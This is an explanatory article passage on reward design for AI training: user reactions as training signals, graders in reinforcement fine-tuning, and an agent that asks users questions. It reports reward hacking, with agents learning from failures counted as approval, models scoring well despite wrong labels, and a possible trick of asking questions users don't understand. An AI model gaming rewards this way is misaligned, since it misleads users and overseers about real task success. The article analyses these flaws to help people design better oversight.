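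Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for reward hacking to succeed when real people are trying to finish their work. The argument is convincing when the user can see that the code doesn't run, but less so when the failure is hidden, as in the booking task.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested both conditions with very small language models that practised by day and trained each night. In a simulated shop, a separate program selected the purchases that had gone well enough to learn from, based on simulated users' reactions. The users knew whether each purchase had succeeded, but some were polite about failures, and one version of the program counted thanks for trying as approval. In three of five runs, the shopping agent learned from one to three such failures on the first night. It then mostly stopped buying anything, and its score fell from about 13 out of 100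 to between 0 and 3.

The next version of the program first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. Four of five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by agents trained on the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, and by day 60 the four runs' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22.

Kongsilp then ran a customer-service test in which simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. The program read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it chose for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Better software for reading reactions can't solve this, because the customers didn't know whether the agent had made the change. The product would have to show them the result before asking what they thought of it.

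### Subject specialists who write the grader

Reinforcement fine-tuning gives subject specialists more control by letting them define the reward. It is meant for tasks with answers that someone can check, such as assigning medical codes or applying tax rules. OpenAI's guide sets out five steps:

1. Write a grader, which gives each of the model's answers a score.
2. Upload example questions, keeping some aside for testing.
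3. Start the training.
4. Watch the average reward, try out intermediate versions, and change the examples or grader if necessary.
5. Put the trained model to use.

Unlike someone rating ChatGPT, the specialist knows that they are training a model and can test the result.

In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. It gives a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. The grader gives the label 1 point if it matches the specialist's and 0 otherwise. Another language model compares the explanation with the specialist's and scores it from 0 to 1. The reward is

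reward = 0.5 × label + 0.5 × explanation

One question asks whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy doesn't mention this, so the right label is "needs review". Suppose the model answers "no" and explains that the policy doesn't mention encryption in transit. The label is wrong, but the explanation closely matches the specialist's and could earn full marks:

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

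A correct label with a worthless explanation also earns 0.5. The model that scores explanations doesn't receive the label, so its score can't reflect whether the explanation matches the label.

This matters for anyone watching the average reward. Suppose that one trained model gets every label right but its explanations score only 0.5, while another gets 40% of the labels wrong and its explanations all earn full marks:

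| | All labels right | 40% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average label score | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average explanation score | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average reward, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Average reward, 80% of the weight on labels | 0.90 | 0.68 |

With equal weights, the second model looks better, although a security specialist would probably want the first. Changing the weights reverses the order, so a specialist has to decide how much each part matters, as users do when they set the points for a robot.

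The scoring instructions can also contain mistakes. One of OpenAI's sample answers says that the company may comply with European data protection law but doesn't provide documentation. The instructions give this answer 0.5 for being partially correct, although the policy says that customers can get the documentation. Such an answer would still earn 0.25 if its label were wrong.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* advises specialists to test the scoring model on several answers, including correct ones, and to watch for shortcuts that earn high scores without real skill. The specialists must first agree on the right answers. If two careful people often disagree, OpenAI recommends rewriting the question, adding context or splitting up the task until they agree. The model being trained must also succeed occasionally before training starts, because training has nothing to reinforce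 if every answer earns the same score.

Nie and colleagues found that agreement among annotators can matter more in test data than in training data. Three annotators each chose the more engaging of two answers. A reward model trained on all their choices, including conflicting ones, matched their unanimous choices 70.6% of the time, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on unanimous choices. But when the researchers tested reward models on a single annotator's choices, training seemed to have made almost no difference. They caution that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement in training data too.

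Reinforcement fine-tuning on OpenAI's platform has probably ended already. OpenAI closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Other existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, but the guide lists o4-mini as the only model available for reinforcement fine-tuning, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026.

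### An agent that learns to ask

Non-experts may be unable to write a grader or judge a long technical answer. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, propose an agent that asks them what they want before another model does the work. The user types a request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The agent divides the project into small topics and asks mainly multiple-choice or ranking questions about each. The user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the software adjusts the remaining ones to fit the answers. A language model then writes a detailed plan for the website.

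The researchers started from plans based on real websites and measured what share of each plan's requirements the new plan met. The questions helped even without reinforcement learning. With GPT-5, the new plans met 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. The paper's headline improvement of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the score rose from 0.359 after an ordinary conversation to 0.554. But the ordinary conversation did unusually badly with that model. The improvement was 19% over Google's coding tool, which asked no questions and scored 0.464.

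Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. Its user reward was

user reward = −(number of "don't care" replies / number of replies)

If the user doesn't care about 3 of 12 questions, the reward is −0.25. A second version added an "expert" reward for questions and plans that came closer to the original plan. The expert was a language model that could see the original plan, which a real user's tool wouldn't have.

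| Training | Score with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the plan | Score with GPT-5 writing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.527 | 0.616 |
| User reward only | 0.536 | 0.629 |
| User and expert rewards | 0.559 | 0.659 |

The user reward alone produced only about 30% of the improvement that the two rewards produced together. Its gains also carried over unevenly to topics outside the training, which covered two of the plan's five parts. The paper reports that both versions improved on the other three, but when Gemini wrote the plan, the user-only version's average score on those parts fell from 0.500 to 0.487.

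The formula also doesn't penalize the agent for "don't know," so an agent could improve its reward by replacing questions that users don't care about with questions they don't understand. The researchers don't report that this happened, but anyone building a tool with this reward would need to watch for it.

A language model played every user in the training and could consult the original plan, so its "don't care" was probably more reliable than one from a person who might be tired or might not see why a question matters. One hired non-expert tried the question-and-answer method on ten cases, using GPT-5 instead of the newly trained agent. The plans improved as this person answered more questions, but the researchers had supplied the requirements, so even this trial didn't test whether the method can draw out a person's own wishes.
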